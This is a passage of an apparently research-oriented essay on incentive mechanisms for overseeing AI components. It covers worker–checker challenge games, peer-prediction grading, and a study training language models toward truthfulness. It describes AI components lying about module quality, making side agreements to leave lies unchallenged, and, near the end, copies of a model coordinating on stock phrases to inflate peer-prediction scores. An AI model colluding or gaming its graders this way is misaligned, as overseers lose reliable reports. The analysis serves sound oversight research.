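Nobody needs to prove that the code is safe, because the designer treats the absence of a failing test as a sign of safety. This is reasonable only if the reviewers can find a failing test whenever the code is unsafe, so a reviewer that suspects a flaw but can't write a test that exposes it is no help. The designer must also be able to tell a valid test from one that fails for an irrelevant reason, which is usually much less work than reviewing the whole patch.

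## Adding a stage in which one AI can challenge another

Hard evidence helps only when a component can prove what it knows, and many judgements about quality cannot be proved. A designer can also get around Maskin monotonicity by having the components move in turn, so that one can challenge the other's report. The economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that such mechanisms can fully implement almost any social choice function, provided the designer can transfer rewards between the components. Their result relies on a stricter definition of equilibrium than Nash's.

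A subgame is what remains of a game from some point at which everyone knows what has happened so far. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that play never reaches. This rules out equilibria that rely on threats a component would not want to carry out. When a game has finitely many moves, we can find these equilibria by solving the last move first and working back.

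### A worker, a checker and an offer

Suppose a worker AI writes a software module and a checker AI reads it. Both know whether its quality is high or low, but the designer does not. The worker will later receive credit for how the module performs in use, and the expected credit is 14 points if the quality is high and 10 if it is low. The designer wants to deduct the expected credit in advance and give it to the checker, so that the worker gains only if the module performs better than expected for its quality. The worker can therefore save 4 points by reporting a high-quality module as low-quality.

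The designer sets these rules:

1. The worker reports "high" or "low". After "high", it pays 14 points and the game ends.
2. After "low", the checker can let the report stand or challenge it. If the report stands, the worker pays 10 points and the game ends.
3. A challenge costs the worker a fine of 9. The designer then offers to let the worker keep its credit for 6 points. If the worker accepts, the checker receives those 6 points and the fine. If the worker refuses, the checker also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the credit.

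The rules and numbers come from an example about a buyer and a seller that Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, took from Hart and Moore. They give the following payoffs, with the worker's first and the checker's second:

| How the game ends | Quality is high | Quality is low |
|---|---|---|
| Worker reports "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
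| "Low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, worker accepts the offer | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenge, worker refuses the offer | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

The first case is a high-quality module, solved backward from the last decision. A worker that has lied and now faces the offer loses 1 by accepting and 2 by refusing, so it accepts. The checker foresees this and challenges, because it earns 15 by challenging and only 10 by staying silent. The worker foresees the challenge, which would leave it with −1, so it reports "high" and gets 0.

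If the quality is low, a worker facing the offer loses 5 by accepting and 4 by refusing, so it refuses. The checker would then lose 4 by challenging, so it stays silent. The worker reports "low" and gets 0, rather than the −4 it would get from reporting "high". In both states the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the honest one, and nobody pays a fine.

The offer works because only one of the two kinds of worker accepts it at this price. Refusing is worth half the credit, so at a price of 6 the worker accepts only if its credit is worth more than 12. Any price between 5 and 7 would also work. The fine has to be larger than 8, because with a smaller one the worker would lie even if it expected a challenge.

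Moore and Repullo's general mechanism puts each component through this procedure in turn. The component reports its own preferences, and the other may challenge the report by naming different ones. If challenged, the first component chooses between two options. The designer picks these options so that a component with the reported preferences would take one, and a component with the preferences named in the challenge would take the other. As with the panel of reviewers, this is possible only if the component's preferences depend on the truth.

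### Why the extra stage helps

The designer's goal in this example is not Maskin monotonic. When the quality changes from low to high, she no longer wants the worker to keep the credit and lose 10 points, but neither component has come to prefer another outcome to that one. The checker cares only about points, so its ranking is the same in both states. The worker now values the credit more, but this outcome already gives it all of the credit, so no alternative has become more attractive by comparison.

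The game therefore has an unwanted Nash equilibrium when the quality is high. The worker reports "low" and plans to refuse any offer, and the checker never challenges. The checker gets 10 by staying silent and would get −2 by challenging, because the worker would refuse the offer. The worker gets 4, which is the most it can get if the checker stays silent. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because the plan to refuse is a bluff, since a worker with a good module would do better to accept.

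The two components gain nothing in total from a side agreement to leave lies unchallenged. When the quality is high, their combined total is 14 points whether the worker is honest, lies unchallenged, or lies and then accepts the offer. An unchallenged lie just moves 4 points from the checker to the worker. The total stays the same because the checker's reward comes out of the worker's deduction. If the checker received a fixed number of points instead, an unchallenged lie would earn the pair 4 extra points at the designer's expense. A checker with goals of its own might also stay silent if it valued hiding the worker's ability more than the 5 points it would lose by doing so.

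Agreements made after a challenge are more damaging. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that staged mechanisms often rely on the threat of outcomes that are bad for everyone, and that they stop working if the players can renegotiate those outcomes. Here the bad outcome is a refused offer, after which the two components lose 18 points in fines. Suppose the quality is low, the worker has honestly said so, and the checker challenges anyway. The worker would normally refuse the offer. But if the checker can promise to hand back 2 points, the worker accepts and loses only 3. The checker then ends up with 13 points from a false challenge, more than the 10 it would have earned by staying silent. The designer therefore has to stop the components from transferring points, or anything else they value, outside the rules.

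### When the two readings can differ

So far both components have known the module's quality for certain, and each has known that the other knows it. Aghion and colleagues relax this assumption very slightly. Each component now sees a signal of the quality that is occasionally wrong. Suppose high and low quality are equally common, and the worker misreads its module once in 10,000 cases and the checker about once in 100.

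Honest reporting is then no longer an equilibrium, because the checker won't challenge a false "low" report. Suppose the checker expects honesty and its own signal is "high", but the worker reports "low". With perfect information, the checker would know that the worker was lying and that it would accept the offer. Now the worker may instead have seen a low signal. Since the worker is much less likely to be mistaken than the checker, the checker puts the chance that the module is good at only about 0.5%. It expects the worker to refuse the offer, so it doesn't challenge. A worker with a high signal can work this out, and it gains about 4 points by reporting "low".

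Making the errors rarer doesn't solve the problem, even if the components can randomise. Aghion and colleagues prove that no sequence of equilibria approaches honest reporting as the errors vanish. Their proof doesn't rule out achieving some goals through equilibria in which components mix honest and dishonest reports.

The bluff returns under a different pattern of errors. Suppose the two signals are equally accurate, but when they disagree the low one is nearly always right. Then there is an equilibrium in which the worker always reports "low", the checker never challenges, and the worker would refuse any offer. If the checker did challenge, the worker would conclude that the checker had seen a low signal and that the module was poor. Refusing is the best response to that belief, so the checker is right not to challenge. With perfect information, the worker could not believe this because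 it would know that its module was good.

This belief is odd, since a challenge would more naturally suggest that the checker had seen a high signal. It is still consistent with sequential equilibrium, a refinement that requires beliefs at unreached points to be the limit of the beliefs Bayes' rule would give if players made rare mistakes. The worker only has to think that a checker with a low signal is far more likely to challenge by mistake than one with a high signal.

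Aghion and colleagues then prove a general result about staged mechanisms with finitely many messages. If such a mechanism fully implements a goal in subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the goal is not Maskin monotonic, then arbitrarily small errors in the players' information can give the mechanism a sequential equilibrium with an unwanted outcome. The proof starts from the unwanted Nash equilibrium that any mechanism for such a goal must have. The staged rules had excluded this equilibrium because it relied on a bluff, and a small amount of doubt makes the bluff believable again. For monotonic goals, a finite one-stage mechanism usually suffices, and slight errors add only equilibria whose outcomes are close to the intended ones.

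The theorem shows that some small error causes trouble, not that every small error does. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that each player typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only errors consistent with this. This restriction would exclude the second pattern above, in which both signals are equally accurate. Honest reporting would still fail in the first, where the worker is already the better informed of the two.

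Both patterns are plausible for AI. A worker that took a shortcut may have much more information about its module than the checker can get by reading it, while two copies of one model given the same file would probably be about equally accurate. In either case, a 1% error rate would be optimistic for most review tasks.

In the first pattern, the problem arises because the checker receives the worker's report before committing to its own. Chen, Holden, Kunimoto, Sun and Wilkening (2023) studied a design in which the two parties report simultaneously, so neither can defer to the other's report.

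### What people do when they can challenge

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a Moore–Repullo mechanism on 348 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne. Half were buyers and half were sellers, and they played 20 rounds with a new partner each time. A container was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who announced its value and paid half that amount. The seller could challenge the announcement. If the seller did, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and was offered the container at a new price, which was 25 if the buyer had announced 20 and 75 if the buyer had announced 70. If the buyer refused the offer, the container was lost and the seller also paid 25.

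In ten of the rounds, both players knew the value exactly. In the other ten, each saw a signal that was wrong 5% of the time for some groups and 10% for others. The table shows how often players made each choice.

| Signals | Buyer honest after a high signal | Seller with a high signal challenged "20" | Seller with a low signal challenged "20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 69.2% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
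| Wrong 5% of the time | 54.1% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 47.8% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

When the signals were perfect, the later stages worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged nearly all lies, and buyers caught in a lie accepted the offer more than 90% of the time. But buyers still lied in about three out of ten cases where honesty was supposed to be their best choice.

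The main reason seems to be fear of a false challenge. In this version, unlike the one with the worker and checker, the seller could also challenge an announcement of 70. An honest buyer earned 35 if the seller let the announcement stand, but lost at least 25 if the seller challenged it. A liar who was caught and accepted the offer still earned 20. So a buyer who expected sellers to challenge honest announcements more than 25% of the time did better by lying, even if the lie was certain to be challenged.

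In a follow-up with 90 people and perfect signals, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurately predicting what sellers would do. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge an honest "70" 30.4% of the time and a lie 58.7% of the time. The true rates were 9.1% and 85.0%. Given the buyers' average beliefs, the expected payoff was about 37 for lying and 17 for honesty. At the true rates, it was about 26 for lying and 30 for honesty, so buyers did have a small incentive to be honest.

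Most of the honest buyers shared this pessimism. In 72.7% of the honest announcements, the buyer's stated beliefs implied that a lie would have paid more. Much of the honesty therefore came from the buyers' dislike of lying, and the incentives alone would probably have produced less of it. Experience did little to correct the mistake, because a buyer who always lies never sees how sellers respond to a truthful announcement. About a quarter of the buyers in the follow-up lied in all of their last ten rounds.

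When Aghion and colleagues removed the seller's right to challenge an announcement of 70, lying fell sharply. Among the 82 people in these sessions, those who played the perfect-signal rounds second lied only 7.1% of the time. The remedy suits cases like that of the worker and checker, where only one party's preferences depend on the truth, but it would not work for goals that need truthful reports from both. Maskin suggested to the experimenters that parties who write their own contract might also overcome such fears by discussing beforehand how to play. AI components could do the same, although they could also use the discussion to make side agreements.

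Noise still had an effect without those challenges. With signals that were wrong 10% of the time, buyers in the second half of these sessions lied in 27.0% of cases. Another 82 people played the original mechanism with signals that were wrong only 1% of the time, and the rate of lying was about the same as when signals were wrong 5% of the time.

This supports the claim that small doubts matter, but it does not directly test the 2012 paper's argument. The buyers' and sellers' signals were equally accurate, so honesty breaks down at a different step. If sellers challenge only when they have seen a high signal, then a challenge to an honest buyer with a low signal means that the two signals conflict and the container is worth 45 on average. The buyer should therefore accept the offer at 25, which gives sellers a reason to challenge honest buyers. Sellers challenged honest buyers about four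 times as often once the signals were noisy. The extra lies by buyers are harder to explain. If players care only about money, the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues think most plausible contains no such lies. The lies appear only when buyers also want to punish sellers who challenge them.

### Retaliation and long chains of reasoning

In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that large fines provoke people to retaliate even against legitimate challenges. A buyer caught lying refuses the offer, at some cost, to hurt the seller. A seller who expects this has less reason to challenge, which makes lying safer.

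Aghion and colleagues report estimates, from an earlier version of that study, that people would give up between $0.17 and $0.46 to take $1 from a seller after a legitimate challenge. They set the payoffs in their own experiment so that retaliation cost $0.60 per dollar, and saw little of it. But under the worker and checker's payoffs, a worker caught lying about a good module loses only 1 extra point by refusing the offer, while the checker loses 17. The worker therefore gives up about 0.06 points for each point the checker loses, which is well below the estimated range.

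A designer could lower the price of the offer so that the worker loses more by retaliating. At a price of 5.1, refusing would lose the worker 1.9 points and the checker 16.1, so the worker would give up about 0.12 points for each point the checker lost. The price can't go below 5, because a worker with a poor module would then accept too, so this change alone is not enough. Fehr and colleagues instead built a model of retaliation into the theory and used it to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling.

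Aghion and colleagues summarise two other experiments, which tested Abreu–Matsushima mechanisms, with their small fines and many rounds of elimination. In Sefton and Yavaş (1996), versions with 8 and 12 stages gave players the right incentives in theory but performed worse than a 4-stage version that did not give them those incentives. Katok, Sefton and Yavaş (2002) tested both simultaneous and sequential versions and concluded that people reason through only a few rounds of elimination. The designer thus faces a trade-off between large fines, which provoke retaliation, and small ones, which require longer chains of reasoning than people manage.

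### From human subjects to trained components

Some of these failures may be specific to people. The rules don't make a caught worker spiteful, although a model trained on human writing could have learned to be. A trained worker also doesn't need to hold any belief about the checker. If training reinforces whatever has earned reward in the past, the worker responds to how often the checker actually challenges, and in the follow-up experiment those rates slightly favoured honesty. Training can also run for many thousands of rounds, while the students had at most 40.

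The persistent liars are a more worrying precedent. A worker that always reports "low" never receives the reward for reporting "high", so training can't reinforce reporting "high". Similarly, in the final stage, if the checker never challenges, training never changes how the worker responds to an offer. A tendency to refuse can then persist indefinitely and keep the checker from challenging.

The designer of an AI system can remedy this by forcing challenges at random during training, which the experimenters did not do. A forced challenge carries no information about what the checker saw, so a worker with a good module has no reason to doubt its signal, and training will teach it to accept the offer. The checker then profits from challenging lies. If the forced challenges continue after training, some honest workers will pay fines, so the designer achieves her goal only approximately.

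Forced challenges don't help when the worker is much better informed than the checker. Even if the checker has learned exactly how workers respond to an offer, it may still let a false "low" stand because it trusts the worker's reading more than its own.

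## Graders paid by comparison with other graders

A worker that later earns credit for its module has a stake in the truth, which the designer can use to test its reports. Graders often have no such stake, because they only read an answer and give a verdict. If nobody ever checks the answer, the designer can only compare their verdicts with one another. If she pays them to agree, always approving pays better than grading honestly.

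Peer prediction pays a grader for how well its report predicts another grader's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed the method for human reviews of products, papers and proposals.

### Turning a report into a forecast

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater has a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. Good experiences are common, so a rater who has had a bad one still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good one. If she earned points for agreeing with the next rater, she would say "good".

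The designer knows these figures, so he can turn each report into a forecast. If the rater says "good", he forecasts a 71% chance that the next rater will say "good". If she says "bad", he forecasts a 54% chance that the next rater will say "good". He then pays her according to how well the forecast fits what the next rater says.

To do this, he needs a scoring rule, which assigns points to each combination of forecast and outcome. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster maximises her expected points only by stating the probabilities she believes. One such rule is the quadratic rule:

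R(q, x) = 2q(x) − Σ q(y)²

Here x is the outcome that occurred, q(x) is the probability the forecast gave it, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. If the forecaster's belief is p, her expected score is Σ p(y)² − Σ (p(y) − q(y))². The forecast affects only the second sum, which is zero when q equals p. Misreporting her belief therefore lowers her expected score by the squared distance between q and p.

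The logarithmic rule, ln q(x), is also strictly proper. Under it, a rater who has had a bad experience expects a score of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69 from an honest report and 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75 from a false one.

Honesty is an equilibrium whenever different experiences lead to different beliefs about the next rater, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. If the next rater is honest, predicting her report is the same as predicting her experience, and only a truthful report from the current rater produces the forecast that the current rater would make. Raters don't have to calculate anything, but they have to trust the designer to calculate correctly. The designer can multiply all the scores by a constant to make careful reading worthwhile, and add a constant so that nobody ends up with a loss.

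This argument assumes that the next rater is honest. If she says "good" regardless of her experience, saying "good" earns ln 0.71 = −0.34 and saying "bad" earns ln 0.54 = −0.62. Everyone always saying "good" is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays more than honesty, which earns −0.63 on average. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early peer-prediction schemes had uninformative equilibria like this one that paid better than honesty.

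### Two agents who must report and act

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what AI agents do as well as what they report. In their example, the state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents see the signal H. In state 0, one randomly chosen agent sees L and the other sees H. The designer earns 1 if both agents take the action that matches the state, and 0 otherwise. Each agent always prefers action 1, so an agent that sees L would rather not report it.

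An agent that sees H believes that the other saw H with probability 2/3. An agent that sees L is certain that the other saw H. The quadratic rule turns these beliefs into the following scores:

| Own report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

The designer tells both agents to take action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise. She multiplies the score by a positive number Λ, subtracts whatever the agent gains from action 1, and imposes an unlimited penalty for disobedience. Only the score then matters to an obedient agent. If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees H has an expected score of 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An agent that sees L has an expected score of 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The designer earns 1.

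Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method works for any finite number of types and any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that different types of an agent hold different beliefs about the other agents. A false report lowers the expected score by at least Λδ, where δ is the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of two types. If an agent could gain at most M from a false report, setting Λ to at least M/δ deters it. The designer must know what every type believes about the other agents and be free to set rewards as large as she likes. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark.

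The result is a case of partial implementation, and the example has other equilibria. The following calculation isn't in their paper but uses only their scores. Suppose the first agent always reports L and the second always reports H. The first earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by reporting H, while the second earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by reporting L, so neither gains by changing. Both agents take action 0 in every state, so the designer earns 1/2 on average. The first agent scores 1, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. Raising Λ doesn't remove this equilibrium, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

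The second agent does badly in this equilibrium, but in another, both agents earn the same average score as under honesty. Suppose each agent ignores its signal and reports H at random with probability 5/6. Each then earns 2/3 on average whether it reports H or L, so neither gains by changing its strategy. The designer again earns only 1/2.

Agents that can make a binding side agreement can score higher still. If both always report H, each scores 7/9. This isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could score 1 by switching to L, so the agreement would need enforcement.

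### Scoring across many tasks

Two honest graders' verdicts match more often when they judge the same answer than when they judge different answers, but if both graders approve everything, their verdicts match equally often in either case. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this difference to design a scheme for yes-or-no reports. Each grader judges several answers, some of which another grader also judges. A grader gains a point if the two verdicts on a shared answer match, and loses a point if its verdict on one answer matches its partner's verdict on a different one.

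We can apply this scheme to the two graders from the first example. Each is right 80% of the time, and half of the answers are correct. In the last row of the table, both graders instead approve long answers and reject short ones. Half of the answers are long, and length is unrelated to correctness.

| What both graders do | Match on the same answer | Match on different answers | Expected score |
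|---|---|---|---|
| Report the signal | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always approve | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of the signal | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Approve only long answers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Constant approval had the highest reward of any equilibrium when graders were rewarded for agreement, but here it earns 0 on average. It is still an equilibrium, because no strategy earns more than 0 on average against a partner that always approves, though a grader also loses nothing by being honest with such a partner. Under the agreement reward, a 26% chance that the partner always approved was enough to make honesty the worse choice. Here, honesty is better than constant approval if there is any chance that the partner is honest.

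*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, by Shnayder and colleagues, extended the approach to tasks with more than two possible reports. Its standard, informed truthfulness, requires that graders earn at least as much when all are honest as under any other combination of strategies, and strictly more than under any in which they ignore their signals. Yuqing Kong later designed a multi-task payment that makes honesty a best reply to whatever the other graders do. The uninformative equilibrium still exists under this payment, because a grader whose partner always gives the same report earns the same amount whatever they report.

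Schemes with only one task can achieve something similar. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), agents make predictions one after another, and every agent except the first earns nothing in the uninformative equilibrium. According to the paper, the only earlier single-task scheme with this guarantee was by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu.

The last row of the table is harder to deal with. Graders who judge by length agree perfectly, while careful graders sometimes disagree, so judging by length scores higher on every measure of agreement. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that this problem affects several published schemes. If all graders can see a low-quality signal with little effort and no error, reporting it can be an equilibrium that pays every grader more than honest reporting does.

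The same paper covers designers who can check some of the answers themselves. Its subtitle is "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", and a numerical example shows why. Suppose the designer pays 1 point for a correct verdict on each answer she checks and uses the multi-task scheme for the rest. If the partner judges by length, a grader who approves a long answer that looks wrong gains 1 point on average if it is unchecked and loses 0.6 if it is checked. The designer would have to check more than 62.5% of the answers to make honesty the better choice. If she instead paid a flat rate for every unchecked answer, any amount of checking would be enough, as long as the reward covered the effort of reading.

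### Best-paying is weaker than unique

Most of these repairs try to make honesty the equilibrium that pays graders the most, so that they have no reason to agree on a different one. But this falls short of full implementation, which comparing reports alone usually can't achieve.

Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck's *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) goes furthest in making honesty the best-paying equilibrium. It classifies all the equilibria of the original peer-prediction scheme when there are two possible signals. With a carefully chosen scoring rule, honesty pays more than any other informative equilibrium. A slight change to the scheme then makes it pay more than the uninformative ones too.

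Equilibria in which graders merely relabel the answers limit this approach. With the two graders' symmetric signals, any payment based on the verdicts is the same on average whether both graders invert their answers or both report honestly. Honesty can pay strictly more only if there is some imbalance between the labels.

A relabelled equilibrium may be the least harmful of the unwanted ones, because its reports contain as much information as honest reports. When both graders invert their verdicts, the verdicts they agree on are nearly always wrong, so a designer who knows the truth about a few answers would soon notice and could reverse the labels. She can't do this with graders who approve everything, because their reports contain no information about the answers.

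Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings instead removed some of the uninformative equilibria. In their scheme, a rater earns the most by agreeing with most, but not all, of the others. If everyone says the same thing, each rater would gain by saying something else. The scheme still has uninformative equilibria, such as one in which three raters always say one thing and a fourth always says the other.

### What people do under peer prediction

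In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested several versions of the Jurca–Faltings scheme in *Trick or Treat*, with almost 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The players imagined they were children who had each received a sweet from the same house. There were two equally likely kinds of house. One gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately saw one sweet, claimed to have one kind or the other, and earned between $0.10 and $1.50 depending on everyone's claims. Each group played 20 or 30 rounds. The players could see a summary of past claims but couldn't talk to each other.

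Gao and colleagues inferred each player's strategy with a statistical model that allowed the strategy to change between rounds. The table shows which strategies the groups ended up playing under four payment rules.

| Rule | Pay when all are honest | Pay when all make the same claim | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three players) | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% always claimed M&M's; about 5% or fewer were honest |
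| 2 (three players) | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% always claimed gummy bears; under 4% were honest |
| 3 (four players) | about $0.90 | $0.80, not an equilibrium | Under 5% reached a three-against-one equilibrium; none were honest |
| 4 (four players) | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% always made the same claim; none were honest |

Under rule 2, the players had to choose between two constant claims that paid the same. Many coordinated without communicating by choosing gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some later gave that as their reason.

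Rules 3 and 4, which test the repairs, kept groups away from uninformative equilibria, but no group settled on honesty. Under rule 3, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing. Under rule 4, honesty paid more than three times as much as always making the same claim, yet only 16% of players were honest throughout. Players earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they could have expected if everyone had been honest, so they had little financial reason to switch to honesty.

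Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat $0.90 per round, whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. The comparison is imperfect because these people played alone and saw nobody else's claims. Honesty also took no effort in this game, whereas a grader paid a flat rate might not bother to read the answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks in which honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour.

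Other evidence from human subjects is mixed. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, rewarded honesty. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* cites a 2014 study in which uninformed equilibria did not appear to be a problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a later trial on long-range forecasting that was largely inconclusive because forecasters in every group did worse than random guessing.

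A flat reward gives training nothing to reinforce, so a trained model keeps whatever honesty it already had. A reward based on other graders' reports changes the model, possibly for the worse. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that graders who gradually adjust to simple rewards for agreement tend to drift towards an uninformative consensus.

### Peer prediction with language models

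Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's single-task scheme to language models that write free-form answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both with and without reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read is paid for the improvement:

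score of s = Σ [log Prⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Prⱼ(Aₜ)]

Here Aₛ is the answer that earns the score, Aₜ is the answer the expert predicts, and Prⱼ is the probability expert j assigns to Aₜ. The sum runs over the other participants t and all the experts j. Before each prediction, the expert sees three earlier questions with the participants' answers, which show how each participant tends to write. The expert supplies the probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to know what participants believe about one another, unlike in Bergemann and colleagues' example.

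The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict other answers, including wrong ones, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes. For training, Qiu and colleagues pair the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one.

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on the probability of every combination of private answers. Honest reporting by everyone is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff.

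The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In any equilibrium, the experts correctly interpret whatever code the participants use, and a participant's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the others' answers. Changing an answer by a fixed rule can't add information about anything else, so honest answers earn the highest expected score.

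The theorem does not rule out other equilibria. If everyone gives the same answer to every question, the mutual information is zero, and no participant can raise it alone. If everyone applies the same reversible code to their answers, the mutual information is unchanged, so the coded equilibrium pays as much as honesty. For the two graders with 80% accuracy, honest answers and inverted answers would both pay about 0.066 per question, and constant approval would pay 0. A code would be harder to sustain with an expert that interprets answers in their ordinary sense, although it might learn the code from the three earlier questions.

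**The second theorem** drops the shared prior. Each participant and expert has its own prior, drawn independently from one common distribution. Two constants limit how widely beliefs can vary. I₀ bounds how strongly any prior links one participant's answer to another's, and L₀ bounds how far two priors can differ about how likely an answer is, as a ratio on a log scale. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody expects to gain more than ε by deviating, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

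16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ),

where |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. This version averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

For a four-option question with I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires more than 1.5 million of each. In the appendix, the condition has a term with ε² in place of ε, which would make the requirement larger still. The condition is sufficient, so smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't cover experiments with four participants and one expert. It also doesn't guarantee that honesty remains the best-paying equilibrium.

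### The training and evaluation experiments

For the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains and hid the correct answers from the scoring. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The answers came from four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters.

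This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on quality ratings from a model acting as a judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the scores could identify deception without any training. They gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions, using models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters and experts of 135 million to 7 billion. The judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. They explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it depends more on the answer it reads, which makes an honest answer more helpful and a deceptive one more damaging.

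Some of their other results are less favourable to peer prediction. They measured the correlation between scores and correct answers for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Peer prediction's highest correlation was 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower, while a judge of the same size achieved 0.24. A designer who has a judge about as capable as the participants would do better to use that judge directly.

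In another test, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pair of models. The 81% came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, which doesn't fit the claim that weaker experts work better. With participants of up to 405 billion parameters, larger models generally scored higher, but the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

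Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it means the method still needs some ground truth.

### Whether the models could coordinate

Peer scores might only reward participants for resembling the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with three honest and three deceptive models from different model families, and found the same general pattern. They got similar results with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

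They then varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant did better on the whole by being honest, even when the other three were deceptive. Direct comparisons of honest and deceptive participants' scores gave mixed results in that case.

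The participants in these tests had no opportunity to collude, although Qiu and colleagues discuss the tests under the heading of collusion. Each deceptive model followed a prompt to write a false and convincing answer. The paper describes no way for participants to agree on a lie, and no repeated rounds in which they could learn one. The DPO training used answers that had already been scored, so it doesn't show where several models would settle if each kept adapting to the others. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only deception by one participant at a time, and they leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

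The first theorem doesn't cover one form of collusion, because it assumes that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer. Copies of one model can break this assumption by using other things they have in common. Suppose they all use the same rule to end each answer with one of 1,000 stock phrases, and the expert can't work out the rule from the question. The expert can't predict the phrase until it reads one copy's answer, and then it can predict the other's almost perfectly. This adds about ln 1,000 = 6.9 to the score for each pair, whether or not the answers are true.

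Once the other copies use the phrases, each copy gains by using them too, so the side agreement needs no enforcement. Copies of one model might not need to communicate, because they could apply the same rule separately. A designer could remove stock phrases before scoring, but she would have to recognise them first, and the copies could coordinate on word choice or the order of an argument instead.

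## Two agents whose rewards depend on each other's actions

Besides having graders judge the work, a designer can compare the agents that do it. If two coding agents fix bugs in the same codebase and one fixes only a few, the other's results help her tell whether the bugs were hard or the first agent was slacking. *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Multiple Agents* (Demski and Sappington, 1984) studies contracts for two agents who each know their own productivity and something about the other's. Comparing the agents makes honest effort an equilibrium, but it can leave another equilibrium in which both slack, and both agents prefer that one.

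### When one agent's poor results excuse the other's

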